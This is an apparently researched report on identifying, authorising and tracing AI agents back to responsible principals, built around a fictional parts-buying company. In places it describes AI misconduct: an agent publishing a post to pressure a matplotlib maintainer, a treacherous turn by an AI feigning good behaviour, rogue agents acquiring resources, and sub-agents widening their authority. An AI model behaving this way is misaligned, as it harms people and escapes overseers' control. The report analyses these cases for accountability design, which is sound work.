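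Another answer is to require full IDs only from the agents of companies and governments. A personal agent would show a user account and perhaps the model's version, and anyone who wanted to learn more would need a court order. This fits Tern well, since a company that buys parts has a weak claim to anonymity. However, a fraudster could present a commercial agent as a personal one. Requiring IDs for large payments, whoever makes them, would prevent much of this.

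An aircraft's tail number is informative because mechanics log every part they replace, and they replace engines only on the ground. An agent's parts can change unseen, so when a seller checks its ID on Friday, the agent may have different tools and notes than it had on Monday.

Chan and colleagues' rules partly address this by requiring a new system identifier when the model changes. They have no equivalent rule for a change of memory or controlling software, and a seller has to trust the host about any of these changes unless the host can prove what configuration is running. This hardly affects blame, which stays with Tern, but it is a serious problem for a seller who wants to predict what the agent will do.

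### Authenticated delegation

A supplier can use an ID to identify which agent is calling, but not to check whether anyone at Tern authorised the order. The usual shortcut is to give the agent a person's own password or access key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, warns that this destroys accountability, because the supplier cannot tell from its records which actions were the person's and which were the agent's. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of only 21.9% for organisations that treat agents as independent holders of an identity.

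Many websites use a standard called OAuth, which lets a person give software limited access to their account without sharing the password. The software receives a token, a string of characters that it presents with each request. In 2025, South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation, which adapts OAuth to AI agents by using three linked documents.

1. **The user's credential.** Ines, Tern's purchasing manager, logs in. Tern's login system issues a signed statement that she is Ines and works for Tern.

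2. **The agent's credential.** A second signed statement identifies instance A, names Tern as its operator and contains A's public key.

3. **The grant.** Ines approves a third statement, which permits A to order brake parts from one supplier, up to €5,000 in total, until 18:00 on Friday. It refers to both of the other documents, so nobody can attach it to a different agent.

A then sends the supplier an order with the three documents, and signs the order with its private key.

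Now suppose A creates a sub-agent, A1, to buy brake pads. A1 gets its own key and credential, because the supplier couldn't tell the two agents apart if they shared A's key. A also issues A1 a second grant, limited to brake pads from the same supplier, up to €800, for one hour. Each step in a chain of delegation may narrow the permissions but never widen them, a principle Otsuka and colleagues call scope attenuation.

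Each time A1 calls, the supplier's server makes these checks:

| Check | What the server does | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Checks every document against the public keys of issuers it trusts | Forged or altered documents |
| Possession | Checks that A1's private key signed this request | Use of stolen documents by someone without the key |
| Recipient | Checks that the grant names this supplier | Reuse of a grant meant for another company |
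| Time | Checks that neither grant has expired | Orders after Ines's deadline or A1's hour |
| Scope | Compares the item and price with A1's grant | An order for saddles, or for €900 of brake pads |
| Chain | Checks that A1's grant fits inside A's, and that A's came from Ines | An agent that gives itself wider authority |

An order for €640 of brake pads passes, but the same order fails 61 minutes after A issued the grant, even though Ines's own deadline is still days away.

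These checks cover one chain at a time, so they can miss overspending across several chains. A could create ten sub-agents with a limit of €800 each. Each grant is narrower than A's, but together they allow €8,000 of spending, more than the €5,000 that Ines approved. The supplier can prevent this by adding up all the orders that trace back to her grant. If the grant covered several suppliers, none of them would see the full total, and Tern or its payment company would have to track it.

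Many services today skip the possession check and accept bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST notes that operators often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, where a thief can find them. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an addition to OAuth, requires the caller to show that it also holds a matching private key. NIST also mentions Rich Authorization Requests, which allow limits as detailed as the ones Ines set, and Transaction Tokens, a specification for passing information about permissions along a chain of calls.

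A1's part of the example goes beyond current practice. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single delegation well but that no deployed standard covers how to check longer chains of delegation. They argue that no sub-agent should be able to accumulate powers that the person who started the chain did not authorise. At present, a supplier would have to build that check itself.

NIST warns against relying on Ines to confirm every order with the supplier. Attackers already exploit a similar weakness in login systems by sending a person repeated approval requests until the person taps "allow" to make them stop. An agent that asks permission too often trains its user to do the same. Approval is more useful if Ines sets the limits once and reviews only the orders that exceed them.

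#### When the agent has to check who is speaking

The agent faces the same problem when it decides whose instructions to follow. Suppose A takes instructions through Tern's chat system, and a message from "Ines" asks it to approve a new supplier. The name next to the message is a display name. On many services, users can change their display name whenever they like, but they cannot change the account number it is attached to.

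If the controlling software passes only the display name to the model, A has no good way to tell Ines from an impostor. The impostor can also start a new conversation, so that A can't see earlier messages that might have raised suspicion. More careful instructions to the model would help a little. It is safer for the controlling software to look up the account number and reject an impostor's request before the model acts on it, since a persuasive message cannot change the result of that lookup.

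### Standards in late 2026

NIST's work began with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a project at the agency's cybersecurity centre. The centre builds example systems from products already on sale. In April, Otsuka and colleagues wrote that the paper's direction was sound but that it gave no guidance anyone could implement. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project does not cover managing outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may. The project could therefore help Tern control A and A1, but it would not yet help a marketplace seller who receives an order from an unfamiliar Northgate agent.

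The August post drew on public comments about that paper. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Doug Cossa said federal agencies have no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents.

NIST disagrees with Otsuka and colleagues about how much of an identity system for agents has to be new. NIST regards most of the problems as old security mistakes repeated faster, and expects solutions to build on existing standards. Otsuka and colleagues argue that extending systems designed for people will fail, and that agents need an identity system designed from first principles. Yet in their own survey they rate one existing technology for identifying running programs as ready for use and find OAuth adequate for a single delegation,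 which supports NIST's view on the simpler cases. Their argument for a new system is stronger for chains of agents that cross company boundaries. NIST concedes that consumer agents are harder, because a company has little control over a stranger's agent and may not be able to tell it from a human customer.

The IETF took up the subject at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco. Flanagan describes a joint session of its OAuth and WIMSE working groups. WIMSE deals with workload identity, the identity of a running program. Participants discussed an ambiguity in OAuth's client identifiers, which specialists have used loosely for both a piece of software and one running instance of it. The difference used to matter little, but it now determines whether a supplier's records can separate B from A and C.

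A third session, called AUDIT, covered how to trace delegation and interactions between agents. It was a "Birds of a Feather" meeting, where IETF participants discuss whether a topic needs a working group, so it produced no standard. Flanagan suspects that deciding what information to send, and when, will be at least as hard as building the mechanisms to send it.

Anyone can also submit an Internet-Draft, a working document that has no official standing and expires after six months. Sharif submitted his framework as an individual Internet-Draft in August 2026, and it will expire in February 2027 unless he renews it or something replaces it. It defines no protocol, but it describes the gap clearly. Sharif writes that OAuth "authenticates the container", meaning the registered application, but does not identify the agent that makes decisions inside it. Otsuka and colleagues make the same complaint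 about workload identity, which confirms that a trusted process is running but not what it will do next.

Sharif would give every instance an "agent passport", a signed credential that states its issuer, the instance's public key and a trust level from 0 to 4. The agent would sign each operation separately, instead of proving its identity once at the start of a session. Each entry in its log would contain a fingerprint of the entry before it, so that a later change to any entry would break the chain. Tern controls its own logs, so this would help an investigator there detect changes to the record of B's approvals. Tern could still delete the whole log, so someone outside the company would need to hold a copy of at least the latest fingerprint.

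Sharif also surveyed more than 1,900 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to offer tools to agents. He found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, no signed messages and no protection against an attacker who records a message and sends it again. An agent that connects to one of these servers cannot verify that it has reached the right one. Sharif works for a security company and is arguing for a remedy, but the figure fits NIST's account of developers who put features before security.

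The main standards and proposals identify different things:

| Standard or proposal | What it identifies | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| OpenID Connect | A person who logs in | Established |
| OAuth client identifier | A piece of software, or sometimes one instance of it | Established, but ambiguous |
| OAuth access token | A delegation: what software may do on someone's behalf | Established for one step |
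| SPIFFE | A running process, through short-lived credentials | In use |
| WIMSE | A running process, across several systems | In development at the IETF |
| Agent authenticators from FIDO, a login-standards body | An agent tied to a person | Early work |
| Sharif's agent passport | One agent instance | An individual's proposal |

No single entry in the table meets every need. A supplier that receives A1's order needs to know about the delegation and the company behind it, and has little use for the process name. Tern's engineers need the process name to find and stop a faulty instance. For an investigator, the two most useful records are the one that links an instance to a delegation and the one that links the delegation to a person.

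### What a valid credential cannot show

If Tern had set up authenticated delegation before B approved the nine false invoices, every approval would still have passed, because B would have had a genuine credential, its own private key and a current grant from Ines to approve invoices of that size. A grant limited to a list of suppliers' account numbers would have blocked the approvals, but only if B couldn't add to the list. Permissions can limit the harm an agent does when it makes a mistake, but they don't ensure that it will use its powers well.

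A signature made with B's key also does not show that there is only one B. Anyone who can read the file containing a private key can copy the key, even though Sharif defines an agent's identity as non-transferable. Two copies of B with the same key would produce equally valid signatures. A supplier might become suspicious if requests arrived from two cities at once, but a cloud service can also move an honest agent between data centres.

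Some chips create a private key, sign with it on request and never release it, so a thief who copies all of B's files still cannot sign as B. But the chip will sign for any program the machine allows to use it, so several instances could share it. Tern's vault already has this weakness, because all four instances can pay with the credential inside it.

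## Tying an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible

Every copy of Parts Buyer works for Tern, whatever Tern calls it. Many designs therefore make the principal, in this case Tern, accountable for its agents. A company is much harder to copy than an agent, and it has assets and an address where a court can reach it.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes the legal case for tying an agent to a responsible person or company. Monitoring agents, recording their reputations and blocking harmful actions in advance all help, but even perfect monitoring of an anonymous agent doesn't identify anyone to sue. A legal remedy needs two links, one from the harmful action to an agent and one from the agent to a specific person or company. A signature made with the agent's key can supply the first. The second is harder, partly because an honest person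 or company may have good reasons to keep their name private.

Companies that sell identity software for agents mostly register each agent under a named person or organisation and let the platform's operator see the name. The three designs below try to keep the agent tied to that person or organisation without showing the name to everyone the agent deals with.

### Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers

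In August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators attended a workshop on infrastructure for AI agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the identity system that came out of it. It uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, or PPIDs, which lead back to a legal person without revealing who that is. For Tern, it might work like this:

1. Tern registers Parts Buyer with an independent registry, which records Tern as the principal.
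2. The registry issues pseudonyms for the agent. A brake supplier sees 7F2, and a saddle supplier sees K91.
3. The agent presents the right pseudonym with each order. The supplier can ignore it, confirm with the registry that it exists, or ask for more information.
4. If the order goes wrong, the brake supplier takes 7F2 to the registry, which can trace it to Tern.

"Pairwise" normally means that each counterparty gets a different pseudonym, although Hadfield and colleagues do not spell this out. Two suppliers who compared records could not tell from the pseudonyms that they shared a customer. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a license plate, which means little to a passer-by but can be traced to the owner.

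A supplier that wants more information can ask to see parts of the agent's profile. The profile would list the models the agent uses and their test results, the agent's provider, its principal (the person or company it acts for), and what it may do and on whose approval. A bank might insist on knowing who the principal is before making a large transfer, while a shop selling an inner tube might check nothing.

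It is less clear who could unmask Tern without its consent. Hadfield and colleagues write that counterparties and third parties could trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary", which seems to leave the registry to judge what is necessary. As an extra safeguard, they suggest that a neutral third party hold the data in escrow and release it only through due process of law, if the agent has caused harm. Escrow could stop a competitor from unmasking Tern by inventing a complaint, but a supplier with an unpaid bill for €640 might then need a court order that costs more than the bill. The proposal leaves open how serious the harm must be and who would run the registry.

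The system needs no new law, because companies could begin by adopting existing standards. But without a legal requirement, a dishonest operator can decline to register. A reader commenting on AI Frontiers, which published the proposal, objected that it assumes agents will present their credentials voluntarily. Hadfield and colleagues would require more identification for riskier actions, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. That would keep unregistered agents away from banks and laboratories that comply, but would not stop them from sending emails or publishing blog posts.

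### Split-knowledge binding in China

He and colleagues describe a national identity system for agents in China that splits the link between an agent and its principal across two government bodies, an arrangement they call split-knowledge binding. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the principal is but not which agents that person runs. The State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency, knows which agents belong to the same principal but not who that principal is.

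Suppose that Mei, a self-employed bicycle mechanic in Shenzhen, wants to register an agent that buys parts.

1. Mei opens the State Information Center's app, which sends her to the ministry's identity service. The ministry checks her face and identity.
2. The ministry sends the center a reference number and confirms that it belongs to a real person. The number stays the same whenever Mei deals with the center, but any other organisation would receive a different number for her.
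3. The center gives Mei a personal identifier without learning her name.
4. Mei installs the center's connector on her own computer and links her agent. The agent keeps a private key, and the center records the matching public key and signs a credential that ties it to Mei's identifier.
5. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, the connector produces a fresh proof that a verified person is behind it. The service checks the proof and keeps a record, but does not learn Mei's name.

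Mei goes through the identity check only once. To add another agent, she repeats the fourth step. A company follows a similar process, except that its identity comes from the national register of organisations.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Mei's name and the reference number | Which agents she runs |
| State Information Center | The reference number, Mei's identifier and her agents' public keys | Her name |
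| China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the address registry | Her agents' public addresses and keys | Any link to Mei |
| A service the agent uses | Proofs of past calls, and the agent's identifier | The reference number and her name |

Only a judicial or law-enforcement authority may connect an agent to a name. It first orders the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to match that number to a name. Even during the trace, neither agency sees both the agent and the name. A thief who broke into one agency would get names or agents, but could not match one to the other.

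Policy requires both agencies to have a valid legal order before they disclose anything for a trace, but no technical control would block an improper request that came with the right authority. The system does not notify Mei of a trace. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to see who was traced and why, because that body would then hold both halves itself.

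The protection therefore depends on the Chinese state restraining itself. He and colleagues say that state authorities can lawfully compel both agencies, and that the design makes identifying someone harder but does not prevent it. They also say that nobody should deploy such a system where courts do not credibly constrain the tracing authority, but they decline to judge whether China's courts do. The lead author runs a company with a stake in the joint venture that operates the platform, and the others work for state bodies involved in the system. They disclose these interests, but outsiders cannot inspect the software.

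A cryptographic alternative would divide the tracing power among, say, five bodies and make a trace mathematically impossible unless three of them cooperated. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better. But the state would probably appoint all five, and China would have to rebuild its national identity service to use the scheme.

The rules for the ministry's identity service took effect in July 2025. As of July 2026, the agent system was complete and in internal testing, registration was voluntary, and a public launch was planned for the third quarter. He et al. report no deployment data. The independent oversight body, the regular reviews of tracing powers and the published statistics on traces are only recommendations.

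The privacy also makes it harder for businesses to block people whose agents cheat them. If Mei's agent cheats a shop, the shop can block that agent, but it will not recognise Mei if she links another one. The State Information Center can cut off all her agents because they share her reference number, but its procedures allow this only on a formal request from an authorised government agency. Which agencies qualify and how Mei could appeal are both unsettled.

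### The algorithmic corporation

Both systems trace an agent to a principal that already exists. Arbel and colleagues would put an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, between the agent and the principal. Suppose Tern's founders set up an A-corp to buy parts.

1. The founders register the A-corp and disclose that they own it. A later sale of their shares takes effect only once it is on the public record.
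2. They put €50,000 into it and give its master key to a managing AI.
3. The manager issues limited tokens to other AIs, which work much like the grant that Ines gave instance A.
4. Every act of the A-corp carries a digital certificate. A supplier checks it against a national registry of public keys, which could also list what each key allows. Legally, anything without the certificate is not an act of the A-corp.

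An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not, because the law would recognise no separate agent inside it. If A used a valid token to order the wrong brakes, the A-corp would have to pay. The supplier could sue it without working out which instance placed the order or whether that instance still exists.

The founders would normally lose no more than they had put in. A supplier owed €80,000 by an A-corp with only €50,000 could lose €30,000. Arbel and colleagues accept limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They point out that courts can already hold owners personally liable if they gave a company too little money, mixed its funds with their own, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing themselves. They would also let lawmakers remove the limit if it worked badly.

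Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary use of registration to be enough, because a pedestrian does not choose which company's self-driving car hits them, and a money launderer would prefer not to know who is on the other side of a deal. They would eventually require registration for agents that take significant actions in public, and require businesses to check that those agents are registered.

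Proposals to make agents legal persons have reached legislatures. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed this form of personhood, and that a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July 2026. Hadfield and colleagues think existing tort, property and company law may be enough, and they warn that owners could use legal personhood to shift liability onto an agent.

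#### Would an A-corp become a coherent unit?

Arbel and colleagues also claim that A-corps would solve the harder problem of thick identity, meaning that each A-corp would come to behave as one lasting agent with coherent goals. They reason that an AI needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve almost any goal, so whoever controls an A-corp's assets has a reason to protect them.

An AI with the master key can get more done if it shares power with other AIs, but sharing is risky because the law offers no remedy if one of them misuses the key. Arbel and colleagues imagine one instance of Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul instance holds the key, it might let the other book a car to the airport but not a plane ticket. It would share full control only with AIs it was confident had the same goals. As every keyholder does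 this, control should end up with AIs that have the same goals.

This depends on the keyholder caring what happens to the A-corp later. An instance that exists for twenty minutes and cares only about finishing its task loses nothing if the company goes bankrupt next month. Owners could also weaken the incentive by taking all the assets as dividends and closing the A-corp, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a sensible owner might instead let a productive AI spend some of the money on its own goals, in effect paying it a salary. But Tern's founders would have little reason to do so if Parts Buyer worked just as well without a salary.

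Arbel and colleagues expect keyholders to misjudge other AIs, and sometimes themselves. If two AIs with conflicting goals both gain control of an A-corp, each will rush to spend its money before the other does, until none is left. Over time, the A-corps that survive should be those whose managers have compatible goals, as happens with ordinary companies.

Bankruptcy removes A-corps that waste money, but not necessarily those that are incoherent or dangerous. An A-corp that defrauded its customers without being caught would be coherent, profitable and likely to survive. When an A-corp does fail, limited liability leaves some of its debts unpaid, which harms the people it owes. A coherent A-corp's goals could also change overnight if its founders replaced the model that holds the key.

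Nobody has tested the claim on real A-corps, and Arbel and colleagues' simulation of legal penalties does not show whether groups of models organise themselves around shared goals. The weaker claim, that a supplier could sue an A-corp and collect from its assets, is much safer because it holds even if the AIs inside disagree about everything.

#### Treacherous turns and AI oligarchy

One objection is that A-corps would give money to AIs that are only pretending to be well behaved. Such an AI could make a "treacherous turn", cooperating until it is powerful enough to pursue its real goals. Arbel and colleagues reply that this AI would seek resources anyway, and an A-corp would at least hold them where legal authorities can monitor and confiscate them. They also argue that a lawful way to gain resources would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would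 have a reason to help stop a rogue AI.

These replies are persuasive if an AI gains power slowly and has rivals with different goals. They are weaker if the first hostile act is decisive, since confiscation would come too late. If most A-corps ran on the same model, the rivals might turn hostile at the same time. Arbel and colleagues do not claim that A-corps would solve alignment on their own. They suggest that voters could require developers to vary their training methods so that AIs do not all have the same goals.

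Another objection is that successful A-corps could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that AI will generate a lot of wealth with or without A-corps, and that much of it might otherwise go to the few companies that develop the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, bar them from critical sectors, or let them grow only if they had a good record. These measures would work only if voters could still impose them on very rich companies, which people who worry about AI oligarchy doubt.

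### What European law already does

Existing law can assign responsibility without a registry. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 25*, a company that did not develop a high-risk AI system can still take on the duties of its provider. This happens in three cases:

- **A new name.** The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may divide the duties differently.
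- **A substantial modification.** The company changes a high-risk system in a way that the original assessment did not foresee, and the change affects the system's compliance with the Act or its intended purpose. The system must still be high-risk afterwards.
- **A new purpose.** The company changes what a system is for, and the system becomes high-risk as a result.

Buying bicycle parts is unlikely to count as high-risk. But if Tern set another company's general-purpose agent to screen job applicants, Tern could become the provider of a high-risk hiring system. If Tern bought a finished hiring agent and sold it to other firms as "Tern Talent", the new name would make Tern responsible for the agent as its provider.

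The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since a 2026 amendment, this help expressly includes technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the part of the Act that contains Article 25 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in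 employment and education. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

Even then, the article will cover only part of the problem. Making three identical copies of a hiring agent would not by itself be a substantial modification, and changing its model might or might not be, depending on what the original assessment foresaw. The article also assigns duties to a company without providing a way to find it. If an anonymous operator renames a hiring agent, the operator legally becomes a provider, but an applicant the agent wrongly rejected still does not know whom to complain about.

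### When the principal is a scapegoat or missing

Even a design that reliably traces an agent to its principal can fail, because the principal may have been unable to prevent the harm, or may be dead, bankrupt or out of reach.

Suppose Ines, Tern's purchasing manager, lets instance A arrange the shipping for an order of frames. A hires a freight company's agent. That agent passes the customs forms to a third company's agent, which creates a sub-agent, and the sub-agent files a false declaration. Every permission in the chain is valid. Ines approved the shipment, but she never heard of the last two agents. The freight company relied on the third company, which blames the developer of its model. Ines is the easiest person to blame because the chain of permissions begins with her, but she probably knew the least.

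The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports that workshop participants warned of a "traceability crisis" as agents work across several organisations. Many rules focus on an AI system's developer or the company that deploys it, but integrators, platforms and users also shape what an agent does. Negligence law may be hard to apply because it depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen, and each of these parties may have foreseen very little.

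The workshop's preferred remedy was to decide in advance who is responsible for each stage, for example through strict liability, which makes a party pay even if it was not careless. Each company could then buy insurance and set limits on its agents. The choice of who pays would also affect how people use agents. If platforms had to pay, they would restrict what agents could do and demand strict identification. If customers had to pay, they would adopt agents more cautiously.

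Strict liability answers much of the scapegoat objection if it falls on Tern rather than Ines. Tern chose to use agents, profits from them and can insure itself. It could compensate anyone harmed by the false declaration, then try to recover the money from the company whose agent filed it. Ines's approval alone does not settle whether she did anything wrong. A registry should therefore name Tern as principal and record Ines only as the person who gave permission.

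A fraudster could deliberately create a scapegoat by paying a stranger to pass the identity check in the Chinese system, then linking the fraudster's agents to the stranger's identity. Even a trace that worked correctly would then lead to the stranger. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified accounts, as has happened with other real-name systems. Because the check happens only once, one recruit could cover any number of agents. Repeating it for each agent would make the fraud more expensive but also burden every honest user.

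#### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Tracing an agent to its operator can succeed when the operator is a large company. Hadfield and colleagues cite a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which the agents responsible were eventually traced to OpenAI. Tracing is harder when the operator is a private individual who does not want to be found.

In February 2026, an AI agent offered a small code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's response on his blog, The Shamblog, describes the agent's post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The AI Incident Database recorded neither the agent's operator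 nor the model behind it. The agent had a public name and an account on GitHub, where matplotlib is developed, but neither led to anyone who could be held responsible.

The operator came forward later that month. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running agents, and switched between models from several companies, so, as Shambaugh pointed out, no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator then deleted the virtual machine and server it had used. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* summarises a later post in which Shambaugh says the operator remained anonymous and had supervised the agent very little. Shambaugh therefore had an explanation but still could not name the operator in a lawsuit.

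It is less clear how independently the agent acted. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to the case, and a reader commented that nobody could know without seeing the prompt. This matters less for accountability than it seems, because Shambaugh needed to find the operator whether that person had ordered the attack or failed to prevent it.

Any of the three designs could have helped, but only if GitHub had barred unregistered agents from opening accounts. With a PPID, Shambaugh could have gone to the registry, or to a court if the link was in escrow. Under the Chinese system, he would have had to persuade the authorities to begin a trace. He could have sued an A-corp without knowing its owner, although one that existed to write free code might have had no money to pay him. None of the designs would have stopped the agent from publishing the post.

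#### Abandoned agents

An agent can also outlast its principal, and a registry entry shows only who accepted responsibility on the day of registration. Arbel and colleagues add that even a living principal may be in another country or have no money. An A-corp helps because its assets remain available to creditors after its owners disappear. A deposit paid at registration could serve a similar purpose. Registries could also make registrations expire unless the principal renews them, so services would start refusing an abandoned agent.

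Expiry does nothing about an agent that never registered. Hadfield and colleagues worry that an agent without a principal might run on poorly monitored computers and earn its own money. They suggest limiting agents' access to payment systems and freezing accounts linked to rogue agents, but they recognise that strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrency, where identity checks are weaker. They therefore also suggest that developers train agents to refuse to use cryptocurrency unless a person has explicitly told them to use it. That might work for a commercial model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusal out of it.

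### The privacy objection

Linking every agent to a person adds to the surveillance risk that agent IDs already carry. The three designs differ in who can access that link.

| | PPIDs | Split-knowledge binding | A-corp |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a counterparty sees | A pseudonym, plus any profile details the agent shares | Proof that a verified principal exists, and the agent's identifier | The A-corp's number and what the agent may do |
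| Who can find the principal | The registry, or a court if the link is in escrow | An authority that compels both agencies | Investigators, and perhaps anyone who reads the ownership record |
| What a victim can do without the name | Complain to the registry | Ask the authorities for a trace | Sue the A-corp |
| Status | Workshop proposal | Built, with launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 | Academic proposal, with related bills in Argentina and Delaware |

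Arbel and colleagues compare an A-corp's credentials to a credit card. A shop can check that the card is valid without learning who the customer is, and the bank reveals the name only if the law requires it. But the rest of their proposal would record changes of ownership publicly, and it describes A-corps as publicly tying AI actions to known humans. The comparison fails if anyone can look up the owners. A company such as Tern could accept that, since its ownership is probably on record already, but a person whose agent books medical appointments may not want their ownership of an A-corp to be public.

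Pseudonyms also have limits. In the Chinese system, the reference number differs between organisations, but the agent's own identifier is the same everywhere. Two shops could use it to combine their records of Mei's agent, though they wouldn't learn her name. Giving each shop a different PPID would prevent this, but neither method would help if the agent's behaviour revealed who its principal was, as it soon would if the agent arranged appointments for one household.

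He and colleagues argue that the right design depends on whether people have more reason to fear companies or the state. If the main danger is that companies will exploit their data, it makes sense to hide names from companies and let the state hold the key. If the main danger is the state, people should hold their own credentials and decide when to reveal them, as the European Union's digital identity wallet allows, but a dishonest principal can then refuse to reveal anything. He and colleagues also point out that in the wallet's current design, the same signature appears each time a person uses a credential. An issuer that saw the signature could therefore link the transaction to that person, even though European law forbids such tracking.

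He and colleagues state the harshest version of the objection to their own system: it lets the state see the whole agent economy and offers privacy only from businesses. They reply that registration is voluntary and that neither agency can identify anyone alone. But registration will become less voluntary as more services demand proof of it, and a law could make it compulsory. Requiring both agencies to identify someone also does not help people whose main fear is a government that controls both.

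They also predict that countries with strong courts will have to refuse tracing requests from countries without strong courts, unless a request meets the refusing country's own legal standards, and that the market for agents will split between these two groups of countries. No agreement between countries yet covers agent identities. If Mei's agent ordered frames from Tern and never paid, Tern might be able to verify that a real person was behind the order, but no court in Tern's country could make the two Chinese agencies reveal who that person was.

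## Recording how agents descend from one another

Tracing the nine false invoices to Tern establishes who should pay for them, but not which of Tern's agents approved them or which others have the same fault. B came from Parts Buyer and D came from B, but nothing inside the agents reliably shows this. Two copies can be identical, and the only information D has about its origins is what B's notes mention. If Tern did not record each agent's origin at the time, an investigator may never find it.

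A lineage records which agent an operator copied, which agent created another, and which took over another's work. *Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists information a network may need about an agent's request, including which agent is acting, for whom, under what authority and for which task. That information covers the moment of the action, but an investigator also has to trace the action back to the agent, its configuration at the time, its ancestors and the person who authorised it.

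### Five events and what to record

| Event | What happens | What the operator should record |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | A name changes and nothing else does | Both names, the identifier behind them, and where and when each name was in use |
| Replacement of a part | An agent keeps its identifier but gets different weights, instructions, tools, memory or controlling software | The part, its old and new versions, and when each running instance switched |
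| Copying | One agent becomes two or more with the same configuration at that moment | The parent and its version, a separate identifier for each copy, and anything the copies go on sharing |
| Merging | The memory or running context of two or more agents goes into one | Every parent, what came from each, and which parents kept running |
| Respawning with inherited context | A new instance starts from what an earlier one left behind | The predecessor, the exact text it passed on, who or what wrote that text, and the credentials the new instance received |

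Each entry also needs a time, the person who ordered the change and the permission that person relied on.

Tern should also record each action. When B approves an invoice, the record should include which instance acted, its configuration at that moment and the grant it used. The version number on a service like Anthropic's doesn't cover the memory or the controlling software, so Tern would have to add versions for those.

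Memory changes every time an agent saves a note, so a separate lineage entry for each change would make the other entries hard to find. The memory store already keeps its own history, so the lineage only has to record which version of the notes was current when the agent acted.

Copying and respawning differ in how much the new instance gets. A full copy of B would start with everything B had, including its running context, whereas D got only the notes. Compaction falls in between. To find out why a compacted instance later made a mistake, an investigator needs both the summary and the text it replaced.

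Merging can spread a mistake. If Tern pooled the notes of A, C and D, all three would have B's note about the false supplier. An engineer with a record of which lines came from D could check those first. Otherwise, the engineer would have to check every line.

### Tern's log in six entries

Suppose Tern kept the log below. Jonas is an engineer there. "Notes 12" means the twelfth saved version of an agent's notes.

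| Entry | Date | What Tern recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | Jonas renames agent 4471 from Parts Buyer to Tern Procurement. Version 1 becomes version 2. |
| 2 | 9 March | Jonas moves agent 4471 to a newer model. Version 2 becomes version 3. The last session on the old model ends on 10 March. |
| 3 | 16 March | Ines approves three copies of version 3: A, B and C. Each starts with its own copy of notes 12. All three use one payment credential. |
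| 4 | 19 March | B approves invoices 301 to 309, on version 3 with notes 31, under a grant from Ines. Jonas shuts B down that evening. |
| 5 | 20 March | Jonas starts D on version 3, with B's notes 31 and the same payment credential. D receives none of B's running context. |
| 6 | 30 March | Ines opens a marketplace account for agent 4471 under the name Northgate Components. |

A real log would have a separate entry for each approval, but this one is enough to answer the investigator's main questions.

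According to entry 4, copy B approved the invoices. According to entry 3, A and C had the same parent and version as B, so if the fault was in the model or the instructions, they have it too.

Entry 5 shows that D received B's notes 31, version 3 of the agent, and the payment credential. The log doesn't include the text of the notes, so the investigator has to open notes 31 in the memory store, where the false supplier is listed as already checked.

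**Who started D?** Jonas did. The entry does not show whether Jonas had read the notes.

Without entry 5, the investigator can still tell that B approved the invoices, but not what D received or who started it. D's payments still appear in the payment company's records, but nothing links D to B. Because D's first payment came after the fraud, the investigator would probably rule D out and leave it running, even though it is the instance most likely to pay the false supplier again.

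If entry 6 were lost, a marketplace seller with a complaint could not use the record to trace agent 4471. The seller knows only the name Northgate Components, and no other entry connects that name to the agent.

### The AGTP identifier chain

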